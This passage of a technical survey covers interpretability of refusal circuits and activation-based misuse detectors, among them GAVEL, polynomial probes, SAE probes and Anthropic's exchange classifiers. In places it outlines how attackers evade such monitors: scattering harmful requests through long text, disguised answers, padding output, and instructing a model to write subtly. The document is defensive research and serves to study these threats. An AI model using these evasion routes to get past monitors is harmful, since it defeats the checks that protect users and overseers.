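- Inhibiting the "harmful request" latents prevented the immediate refusal, but the model wrote something closer to a public safety announcement.
- Inhibiting the latents that identify the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant made it open with a warning instead of its usual apology.

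The first result shows that the refusal depends on latents for the combined danger, and the second shows that recognising the danger and refusing are separate steps. However, none of the interventions removes only the bleach latents or only the ammonia latents, so the results don't show where the model combines the two. The danger latents may activate only when both products are present. Or they may activate for bleach alone, since people often mention the risk of mixing it, and a later latent may apply the stricter threshold. Recording the danger latents on the two harmless requests would help distinguish these possibilities, as would setting each product's latents to zero separately.

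This case is probably easier for a transcoder than the Alex example. Many texts describe the danger of mixing these two products, so training is likely to produce latents for it. A threat followed by a question about the victim's hours is much rarer and has no standard wording.

### What frozen attention hides

A graph with frozen attention can show that information about a threat reached the question's tokens, but not why the model moved it there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links this output to the earlier word "Sally" but omits the important step, in which the model looks for a name that followed "Aunt" earlier in the text.

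Freezing attention can reverse the result of an ablation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request that made the model start a dangerous answer and refuse one sentence later. When they set latents for the start of a new sentence to zero, the model mostly refused directly if attention was frozen, but continued to comply if attention could respond to the change. An ablation should therefore let attention change, as it would in normal use. Repeating it with frozen attention shows how much of the effect passes through attention.

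The disguised request also shows what happens when a model fails to combine two parts. After the model had spelled out the name of the dangerous object, latents for the object and latents for a request for instructions were both active. Latents for a request to make that object became active only after the model had restated the request. When Lindsey and colleagues activated one of these latents earlier, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse immediately. Activating general latents for the object never made refusal the most likely outcome. They suggest that attention had failed to bring the two parts together, but a graph with frozen attention can't confirm this.

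### Products of features on two tokens

Attention decides where to look by calculating a score for each earlier token. The score depends on the activation of the current token, called the query, and that of the earlier token, called the key. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both activations as sums of SAE latents. Apart from terms for constants and reconstruction errors, the score is then:

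score = Σ fᵢgⱼwᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the strength of a latent on the current token, gⱼ is the strength of a latent on the earlier token, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that depends on the attention head (one of the units that carry out attention in each layer). Each term multiplies two latent strengths, as in a bilinear layer, but the latents are on different tokens.

Suppose a latent for Alex has a strength of 2 in the question and 3 in the threat, and the weight for this pair is 0.5. The term is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, or 0 if the threat is against someone else. Attention converts scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With ten other tokens that score 0, the threat's share is e³/(e³ + 10), or about 67%. Without the matching name, the threat's share is 1/11, or about 9%.

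Products like these avoid the parallelogram constraint. A head could have large weights for the pairs Alex-Alex and Maria-Maria, and weights near zero for mixed pairs. It would then bring most of the information about a threat to the question only if the threat and the question concern the same person, and an AND gate in the next MLP could detect the combination. Kamath and colleagues found this kind of matching in harmless text. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appears and the text later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" latent on the last "Mary" interacts with a latent for "the token after Mary" on "Sue". Latents for names of aunts and uncles on the two tokens also interact. Mixed pairs of these latents contribute little.

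To test the Aunt Sally example, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents on "Sally", but only where certain attention heads use them to calculate scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other typical names for aunts. This required changing about 3 to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads apparently compensate for the changed ones. This is another reason to ablate paths jointly, since removing only one may have no effect because another takes over.

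In another test, the model had to give the opposite of the French word "petit" (small). Inhibiting the "opposite" latents on the current token made it give synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand". Inhibiting the "adjective" latents on the earlier token had a similar but smaller effect. If a single product were responsible, removing either factor would have the same effect. The difference therefore fits the researchers' conclusion that the model mixes at least two mechanisms.

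The method has several limits. It explains each token's score but not the competition between tokens, and a threat may receive little attention because another sentence scores higher. If 200 latents are active on each of two tokens, there are 40,000 products to examine for each head. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs instead of transcoders, so they can no longer split the effects that pass through MLPs into exact sums.

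*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of products by looking for a few small groups of directions in which queries and keys match. Scores are high when features of the two tokens align within such a group. Researchers also need to check each head on varied text, because a head can behave quite differently on broad data and on a specific dataset. For example, a head that appears to link threats with questions in a four-cell test might link any two sentences that share a name. HeadVis, a visualisation tool published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, addresses this problem.

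### One transformation in place of many latents

A transcoder latent always writes the same direction, and only its strength changes. To represent 50 kinds of malicious intent combined with 200 kinds of request, a transcoder might need 10,000 latents, one for each combination. A *mixture of linear transforms* avoids this by giving each unit a matrix instead of a fixed output direction. When a unit's gate opens, the unit applies its matrix M to the activation x, and the output is:

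g₁(x)M₁x + g₂(x)M₂x + …

Each g is the strength of a gate, and most gates are closed. In the Alex example, one gate could respond to the wish to hurt someone, and its matrix could turn any question about where a person is into a refusal signal, which would be a product of the threat and the question. Fifty units could cover all 10,000 combinations, including some that never appeared in training.

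*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, describes one version as a preliminary method. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) presents a closely related design, the Mixture of Decoders, which expands an existing layer into tens of thousands of specialised sublayers. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, it balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did. One likely reason is that a transcoder with 64 active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most 64 directions, whereas an MLP can respond along many more. Each sublayer in a Mixture of Decoders is also free of this limit.

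However, a matrix is harder to interpret than a direction. For activations with 1,000 numbers, the matrix has a million entries, and a researcher has to find out what it does to each kind of request. A unit for the wish to hurt someone may have very different effects on questions about working hours and questions about birthdays, and a researcher could not see this from the texts that open its gate.

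### How well the replacement matches the model

All these circuits describe a replacement for the model. Without the error terms, the replacement built with the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

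The error terms restore the right output, but nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find what had triggered the refusal. A rare combination, such as a threat and a question about someone's hours, could also be represented mostly by error terms.

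The researchers also compared how the replacement and original models respond to interventions. One layer after a change to the activations, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they differed considerably more in later layers. The influence that a graph assigned to one latent over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. Graphs are therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but an individual connection can easily be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

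### Latents compared with neurons

The case for transcoders rests partly on the belief that individual neurons are too mixed to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced circuits directly through MLP neurons and found that neurons describe activations as sparsely as SAE latents do. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap also found evidence against it, since neurons rarely added two unrelated concepts to the output at once.

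*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined whether the latents of 13 public transcoders correspond to neurons. It calls a latent a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the later layers of most models, neuron features made up more than half of all latent activity, although they were a much smaller share of the dictionary.

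The remaining latents matched the MLP's computation poorly. The researchers measured this by comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other latents alone reached about 0.05. This matters for the test of AND and OR gates because a latent can have the right strength on the harmful prompt but respond wrongly when the threat weakens.

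Latents that didn't match neurons were also less stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. With a million latents, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activity count separately, so the much larger dictionary did not have many more stable latents than the layer has neurons.

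Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders as a replacement for the MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result when they kept the strongest neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. After they trained one linear correction for the output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

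Transcoders did much better in one test of combinations. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The latent's text contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron's in almost none. This is encouraging for a tool meant to find a threat and a question together. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model really represents the concepts that only transcoders find. The transcoder's own threshold may compute a phrase latent as an AND of two words.

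These results come mainly from transcoders for single layers in models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers checked only two cross-layer transcoders, both for small models, so the findings may not apply fully to the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In those two, latents that relied more on writing to later layers resembled neurons less.

A researcher who finds a threat-and-question latent should therefore train a second transcoder from a different starting point and see whether the latent reappears. If the latent matches one neuron or a small group, ablating those neurons in the original model tests the gate without relying on the transcoder. A latent that matches no neuron could still be real. In Newgas's small networks, every neuron took part in every AND, so a correct description of the gate would not resemble any single neuron.

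## Building a misuse detector from several features

A misuse detector can look for a threat and a question separately in a model's activations, then combine the results itself. Researchers can therefore build one before they know whether the model has a direction or a circuit for the combination. False alarms are a harder problem. Dangerous conversations are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber them even at a low rate.

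### What requiring both parts gains

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations. In 10,000 of them the user asks about a person's schedule, in 5,000 the user is hostile towards someone, and 200 contain both. One detector looks for schedule questions and another for hostility. Each catches 95% of its targets. The schedule detector also raises a false alarm on 1% of all other conversations, and the hostility detector on 2%. If their errors are independent, the alarms are:

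| Conversations | Number | Schedule alarms | Hostility alarms | Both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 200 | 190 | 190 | 180 |
| Schedule only | 9,800 | 9,310 | 196 | 186 |
| Hostility only | 4,800 | 48 | 4,560 | 46 |
| Neither | 985,200 | 9,852 | 19,704 | 197 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,400 | 24,650 | 609 |
| Precision | | 1% | 0.8% | 30% |
| Recall | | 95% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who reviews every schedule alarm has to read 19,400 conversations to find 190 dangerous ones. Reviewing only the conversations that set off both alarms cuts this to 609 but misses about ten of the dangerous ones. A single classifier for the whole combination would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% to do as well, which is far too low to measure on a few hundred harmless examples.

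The gain depends heavily on the errors being independent. In the conversations with neither part, independence means that only 2% of the schedule detector's false alarms coincide with one from the hostility detector. But a football fan who asks when United play and adds "we're going to destroy them" could fool both detectors at once. The next table varies this overlap and leaves everything else the same:

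| Schedule false alarms that also set off the hostility detector | Total alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 609 | 30% |
| 10% | 1,398 | 13% |
| 50% | 5,338 | 3% |
| 100% | 10,264 | 2% |

Each detector's error rates are the same in every row, so testing the detectors separately would not reveal the problem. However, if both detectors miss the same dangerous conversations, recall rises from 90% to 95%.

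The AND rule also has two weaknesses that better detectors for each part would not fix. A user who hides either part evades the rule. The rule also doesn't check whether the threat and the question concern the same person. If both concern the same person in only half of the 200 conversations, precision falls to 15%.

### Sums, products and rules

With a weighted sum, an extremely violent threat alone can outscore a real combination of a threat and a question. A product term avoids this when the question is entirely absent. A written rule is another option: it first decides whether each part is present, then applies AND. In these four cases, the rule counts a part as present if its strength is above 0.3:

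| Conversation | Threat | Question | Sum | Product | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely violent threat, no question (harmless label) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| The same threat, with a remark that slightly resembles a question (harmless label) | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | No |
| Ordinary threat, indirect question (harmful) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Veiled threat, very direct question (harmful) | 0.29 | 1.5 | 1.79 | 0.44 | No |

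The product fails when the extreme threat comes with a faint trace of a question, because multiplying by the large threat value gives this case a higher score than either harmful case. The rule avoids that mistake but misses the veiled threat, which falls just below the rule's cut-off.

The rule has an advantage over the sum because it applies a threshold to each part before combining them, so an extreme threat can't make up for a missing question. Using AND doesn't by itself explain the advantage, since a sum with a threshold can also compute AND when each part is 0 or 1.

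Training data is also easier to collect for a rule, which needs only examples of each part. A learned sum or product needs labelled examples of the harm itself, and dangerous conversations about someone's schedule are hard to collect. However, the designer of a rule has to know the right formula in advance.

Learning the combination can also fail without any obvious sign. In further tests of detectors that should apply a stated policy, Sadhu and colleagues built a direction specifically to depend on the policy. It scored only 0.605, and deleting the policy from the text did not lower its score. Putting the rule outside the model guarantees that the detector applies it, provided the detectors for the individual features work.

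### GAVEL's elements and rules

The most developed system of this kind comes from Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*. It has 23 *cognitive elements*, which are things a model may be doing or writing about, such as making a threat, telling the user to click on something, or discussing taxation. Building and running it takes four steps:

1. Write a few hundred short sentences for each element. For "threaten", these are sentences that contain threats. GPT-4.1 generated them all.
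2. Ask the model to think about the element while revising each sentence. Record the outputs of attention in about 14 middle and late layers as it writes.
3. Train one classifier to give a probability for every element at each token. Each training example carries the label of a single element.
4. During a conversation, mark an element as present once its probability passes a threshold at any token, and check the marks against the rules.

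Training on examples of each element separately avoids having to collect examples of every combination. The 23 elements form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples, but GAVEL needs only 23 sets of sentences. Covering the Alex example would take two more sets, one for hostility towards a person and one for questions about when someone can be found. The current elements don't cover it because they mostly describe the model's behaviour rather than the user's intentions.

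Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote rules for nine kinds of misuse, including these four:

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Creates content AND (tells someone to click OR tells someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Tax scam | Threatens AND taxation |
| Online-shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of seven instructions to the user |
| Election propaganda | Creates content AND electoral politics |

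The phishing rule fires if the model drafts an email that tells the recipient to click on a link. It doesn't fire on a poem, which is only content, or on an instruction to click on a menu, which is only a directive. The rules can also use NOT, although none of the nine does.

For a rule made only of ANDs, the system can also produce a graded score by taking the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities. If a threat has a probability of 0.9 and taxation has 0.01, the score is √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.09, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.46. Like a product term, the score drops when a single element is missing.

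For each kind of misuse, the researchers tested GAVEL on conversations that showed it and on 500 harmless conversations about related subjects. They compared it with a classifier that reads the same kind of activations but learns the nine categories directly. These are the results for Mistral 7B, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed:

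| Misuse | False positives, category classifier | False positives, GAVEL | Balanced accuracy, category classifier | Balanced accuracy, GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 35% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SQL injection (a database attack) | 3% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 7% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Election propaganda | 12% | 2% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
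| Racism | 2% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Tax scam | 1% | 2% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Romance scam | 0% | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Online-shopping scam | 0% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Average | 7% | 0.4% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

GAVEL is clearly better than the category classifier on average, but phishing and elections account for about three quarters of the difference in false positives. The category classifier was more accurate for SQL injection and tax scams.

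### How far the GAVEL results hold

The comparison doesn't show that rules beat a well-trained classifier, because the category classifier was trained on 9,000 malicious conversations, 1,000 for each category, and no harmless ones. It learned to tell phishing apart from racism and tax scams, but not from a company's legitimate email to its customers. GAVEL doesn't train on harmless conversations either, so the comparison is even in that respect. But anyone running a real service could supply some, and Schwarz's probes improved greatly once they were trained on harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones.

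The ranking reverses on everyday conversations, where GAVEL raised more false alarms than the category classifier. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary exchanges with an assistant, and 0.8% of those from a collection of everyday dialogues. The category classifier's rates were 3% and about 0%. Even if 1% of all traffic were misuse and GAVEL caught 92% of it, a false alarm rate of 8.8% would mean that only about one alarm in ten was real.

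The near-zero false-positive rates in the table come from 500 harmless conversations per category, so where the table reports 0%, the true rate could be 0.5%, or 5,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The rates also vary between comparisons in the paper, which reports 0%, 4% and 14% for the online-shopping rule.

The synthetic data probably also make the system look better than it is. GPT-4.1 wrote both the sentences that define the elements and the conversations that test them, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising how GPT-4.1 writes a threat. The researchers also used 50 misuse conversations from each category to set the thresholds. On existing benchmarks, an automated version of GAVEL caught 76% of phishing examples and 91 to 98% of examples of three other kinds of harm, but the researchers don't report false positive rates for those tests.

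The rules also may not describe what the system does. As written, the elections rule covers a candidate's leaflet or a volunteer's email to voters as well as propaganda. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definitions behind the rules, it flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations. Without the definitions it flagged almost none, and GAVEL flagged 1 to 2%. If GPT-4 applied the definitions correctly, GAVEL missed many conversations that satisfy its rule. This helps its precision, but it undermines the claim that anyone can read a rule and know what the detector will flag. A service that wants to ban all election content would block much less than the rule covers.

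GAVEL also provides little evidence about whether a sum of directions captures harmful combinations, because its element detector is a recurrent neural network, a nonlinear model. The network reads activations from many layers, five tokens at a time, and carries information forward from token to token. In 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected, at least one token had two or more elements above their thresholds, which shows that a detector trained on isolated examples can still recognise overlapping elements. In the other 46%, no token had more than one element above its threshold, so the rule combined evidence from different tokens that the monitored model itself may never have combined.

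GAVEL's advantage over GPT-4 is largest on disguised misuse. When attackers padded harmful output with harmless chatter, GPT-4's recall fell to 55% or less in every category, and to 1% or less for tax and online-shopping scams, while GAVEL's stayed above 85%. GAVEL also caught 73% of cases of marketing hidden in medical advice, compared with 24% for GPT-4. But when the researchers told the model to avoid detection by writing more subtly, GAVEL's recall on tax scams fell to 71%, against 91% for GPT-4. The two were roughly equal on undisguised misuse, and GPT-4 is now an old model. GAVEL adds less than 1% to the time Mistral 7B takes to generate a token.

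### Polynomial classifiers

Product terms are the main alternative to written rules. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms of higher degree:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ·z)³ + …

Here z is the average activation over all tokens in the prompt. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each further sum has 64 terms, and the powers go up to five. Because the weights λᵣ can be positive or negative, the probe can subtract one square from another to get the product of a threat feature and a question feature, as in a bilinear layer.

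Averaging over tokens lets the classifier multiply parts that never appear on the same token, but it also weakens the product in long prompts. If the threat and the question each take up a tenth of the tokens, both average strengths fall to 0.1 and their product falls to 0.01.

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one degree at a time. They fit the linear probe and freeze its weights, then fit the squares to improve on its predictions, freeze those, and continue, so that every shorter version of the polynomial is also a working detector. At run time, the classifier starts with the linear probe and turns its score into a probability. It stops if the probability is clearly low or high, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise adds the squares, then the cubes. In several settings, this matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the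 linear probe.

This procedure has a drawback for conjunctive harm, because it uses the product terms only when the linear probe is uncertain. If the probe is already confident that an extremely violent threat without a question is harmful, the classifier flags it before the squared terms can correct the probe.

The researchers trained these classifiers on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many adversarial ones. These are the F1 scores on its test set:

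| Model | Linear probe | Bilinear probe | MLP probe | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe scored 0.04 to 1.4 points higher than the linear probe, with an average gain of about 0.9. For some models and categories of harm, its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher. But every kind of probe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on held-out prompts from the training set, so the change of dataset affected scores about ten times as much as the product terms did.

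The small gain may not come from combinations. The bilinear probe in this comparison adds up squares whose weights can't be negative, so it can't form a true product of a threat feature and a question feature. Yet it beat the polynomial on Llama and came within one point of it on the other models. WildGuardMix also labels only whole prompts, not their parts, so it can't be used to calculate an interaction contrast.

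Oldfield and colleagues can calculate exactly how much each pair of numbers in the activation adds to the score. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and square terms gave a score of 18.11, and the most influential pairs added about 0.005 each. An explanation made of thousands of such small effects is accurate but nearly useless to a person. They suggest using polynomials of SAE latents instead, since latents are easier to name than individual numbers.

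### Sparse latents against dense probes

That suggestion depends on whether SAE latents capture harmful intent well enough. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported mostly negative results. Using Gemma 2 9B, they trained detectors on ordinary and harmful requests, adding jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) to some of the harmful ones. They tested the detectors on other datasets and jailbreaks. They also made harmless versions of harmful requests, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. These cases resemble a conjunction, since the harmful text is dangerous only if the user wants the model to act on it.

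A dense linear probe, which uses every number in the activation, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

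The most informative test of sparse sums trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original activation. This lowered the probe's performance by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. Choosing too few latents can't explain this loss, because the probe used the whole reconstruction. Some information about harmful intent was evidently in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

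Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a simple logical combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent. They list several possible reasons for the failure: harmful intent may not be such a combination, the SAE may lack some of the concepts or represent them badly, or it may represent misleading clues just as well as real ones. They can't tell from their experiment which of these explain it. They also tested only weighted sums of latents, not logical rules. Because they added jailbreaks only to harmful requests, a probe could treat jailbreak wording as a sign of harm.

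Marks objected that the experiment gives little evidence about the quality of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, because the test also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which to keep or remove. A DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. The researcher added that the change in priorities was based on several failed applications.

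Some evidence supports letting people or other models choose the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no consistent advantage for SAE probes, but its preliminary results suggest that these probes generalise better after a language model removes latents with misleading descriptions. For instance, a latent for the English phrase "living room" doesn't help when the test text is in French.

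Other comparisons suggest that whether SAE probes beat dense probes depends on how similar the test data are to the training data. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested probes on an OpenAI model, using passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the passage beat dense probes that used the last token. For harassment, an SAE probe with just ten latents was competitive when training data were plentiful. But the SAE probes generalised worse in two of four tests on a different language or format.

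The gap is larger when the test data comes from a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and held out each one in turn for testing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of a dense probe fell from 0.996 in ordinary testing to 0.912 on held-out datasets, and a probe on SAE latents reached only 0.838. Across the models tested, 28 to 44% of the most influential latents were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets. Named latents are easier to inspect than a dense probe, but a detector can still rely on ones that track the dataset instead of misuse.

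### Logical rules over latents

A few systems use logic to combine SAE latents. The simplest, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), picks latents that fire much more often on toxic text than on clean text and uses them directly as a rule. But toxicity usually doesn't depend on a combination of features, so this resembles a detector for just one part of a harmful combination.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, compared several rules over 134 latents in Llama 3.2 1B. They used 250 disguised harmful requests and 250 safe ones, and searched for the settings with the largest difference between the two rates:

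| Rule | Harmful requests caught | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 latents fire | 0% | 0% |
| Any latent fires | 93% | 91% |
| At least 8 firings by count | 83% | 41% |
| At least 8 latents fire on the same token | 79% | 22% |

Requiring several latents on the same token helped, but the rule still blocked 22% of safe requests, which would make a service unusable. The latents were also poorly suited to the rule because they came from the first layer and each responded to several categories of harm. Combining latents with AND is useful only if each one represents a condition that the harm requires, such as a threat or a question about someone's schedule.

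*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) uses an algorithm to find the rule. The algorithm turns each latent into a yes-or-no signal, such as whether the latent fires anywhere in the prompt, and builds a small circuit of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. One of the paper's methods converts a weighted sum of these signals into gates, which is possible because a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs with a threshold is a logical function. On 24 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, circuits averaging 3.8 latents and 3.5 gates reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a probe on all 16,000 latents in one layer.

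The circuits nearly tied with the larger probe in large part because they could read every token and several layers, while the probe read only the last token at one layer. With the same access as the probe, circuits of up to five gates scored 7.6 points lower. Their main advantage is that they take little compute. Running a thousand of these monitors together slowed the model by only 2 to 3%, so a service could run a separate rule for each of many combinations.

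GateWatch's method of selecting latents suits AND combinations better than XOR. It ranks each latent separately by how much more often it fires in one class than in the other. In a balanced four-cell test for the Alex example, the threat latent fires on every harmful prompt and on a third of the harmless ones, so it ranks highly with a difference of two thirds. If the label were XOR, the same latent would fire on half of the prompts in each class. The difference would be zero, so GateWatch would discard the latent even though its circuit has an XOR gate.

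## Detecting combinations spread over a conversation

A user can write about wanting to hurt Alex in one message and, forty messages later, ask when Alex leaves work. Neither message contains the whole combination, so a monitor that checks each message separately will miss it. The monitor has to keep track of the earlier threat or rely on the monitored model having kept track of it.

### Three ways to carry the first part forward

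The most direct method is to store each part when a detector finds it, as GAVEL does when its rules combine elements from different tokens. This works even if the model no longer attends to the threat. But the monitor has to detect the threat when it appears, and a veiled remark may become alarming only when the question arrives. The memory can instead be a learned set of numbers, which *DeepContext* (2026) updates after every turn so that signs of risk can accumulate.

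A probe on the latest tokens stores nothing and takes almost no computation, but it works only if attention has brought information about the threat to the question. Adding a question at the end of the prompt can help. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added text asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then probed the last token. This worked about as well as scoring every token and taking the highest moving average. Both methods beat a separate classifier that used about 2% as much computation as the main model. In the paper's illustrative figures, the added text takes about 3% of the model's computation and the moving average about 0.1%. For the Alex example, the added text could ask whether the user has threatened the person they are asking about, which would prompt the model to combine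 the threat and the question at a known token.

The third option is a separate language model that reads the whole exchange. It can check whether the threat and the question concern the same person, and whether the threat was only a line from a film. The main drawback is the extra compute needed to run a second model on every conversation.

### Judging each answer with its request

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text, and the request often became recognisable only when the model began to put the pieces together in its answer. They could also get the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the request. Even an undisguised answer such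 as "half past five" can be harmless by itself but harmful if the request was for the time a threatened person leaves work.

The system they published in January 2026 uses a single *exchange classifier*, which classifies the request first, then each new batch of the answer together with everything before it. Testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and a method that worked on more than five counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

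This evidence is weaker than it looks. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The exchange classifier also judged answers with a larger model than the old system did, so some of the improvement may come from the model's size rather than from reading the request.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can use a low threshold. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and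 a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the exchange is refused.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
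| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system's flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries, was measured in a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The vulnerability rate in the last row is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts.

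### Training a probe to wait for the second part

Anthropic's probe has to produce a score at every token while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same threat against Alex. The user then asks when Alex leaves work in one exchange and whether Alex enjoys work in the other. Ordinary training pushes the score at the threat towards 50%, because half of the exchanges that begin this way are harmful.

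The researchers avoid this by weighting each token's error by e raised to the power of its score in log-odds, so a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. This weighting has two effects that a detector for a combination needs. In the harmful exchange, training concentrates on the tokens that already score highest, so the score at the threat can stay low until the question arrives. In the harmless exchange, any high score receives most of the weight, so training pushes it down.

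The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one unusual token can't trigger an alarm. When the probe is in use, they replace this window with a moving average. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, a probe trained with both the weighting and the smoothing missed fewer attacks than one trained with either alone. But 16 tokens are too few to connect a threat with a question several messages later, so the probe still depends on the model's attention for that.

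Combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, probably because its errors overlapped less with theirs.

### Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to detect cyber misuse from the activations of one layer of Beam, a large language model. The network has its own memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token, so its score can depend on earlier messages.

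The training data contained about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. Each chunk was a request, an action or an explanation, and a language model labelled it using the conversation up to that point. This labelling suits conjunctive harm because a question about Alex's hours can get a different label if it follows a threat.

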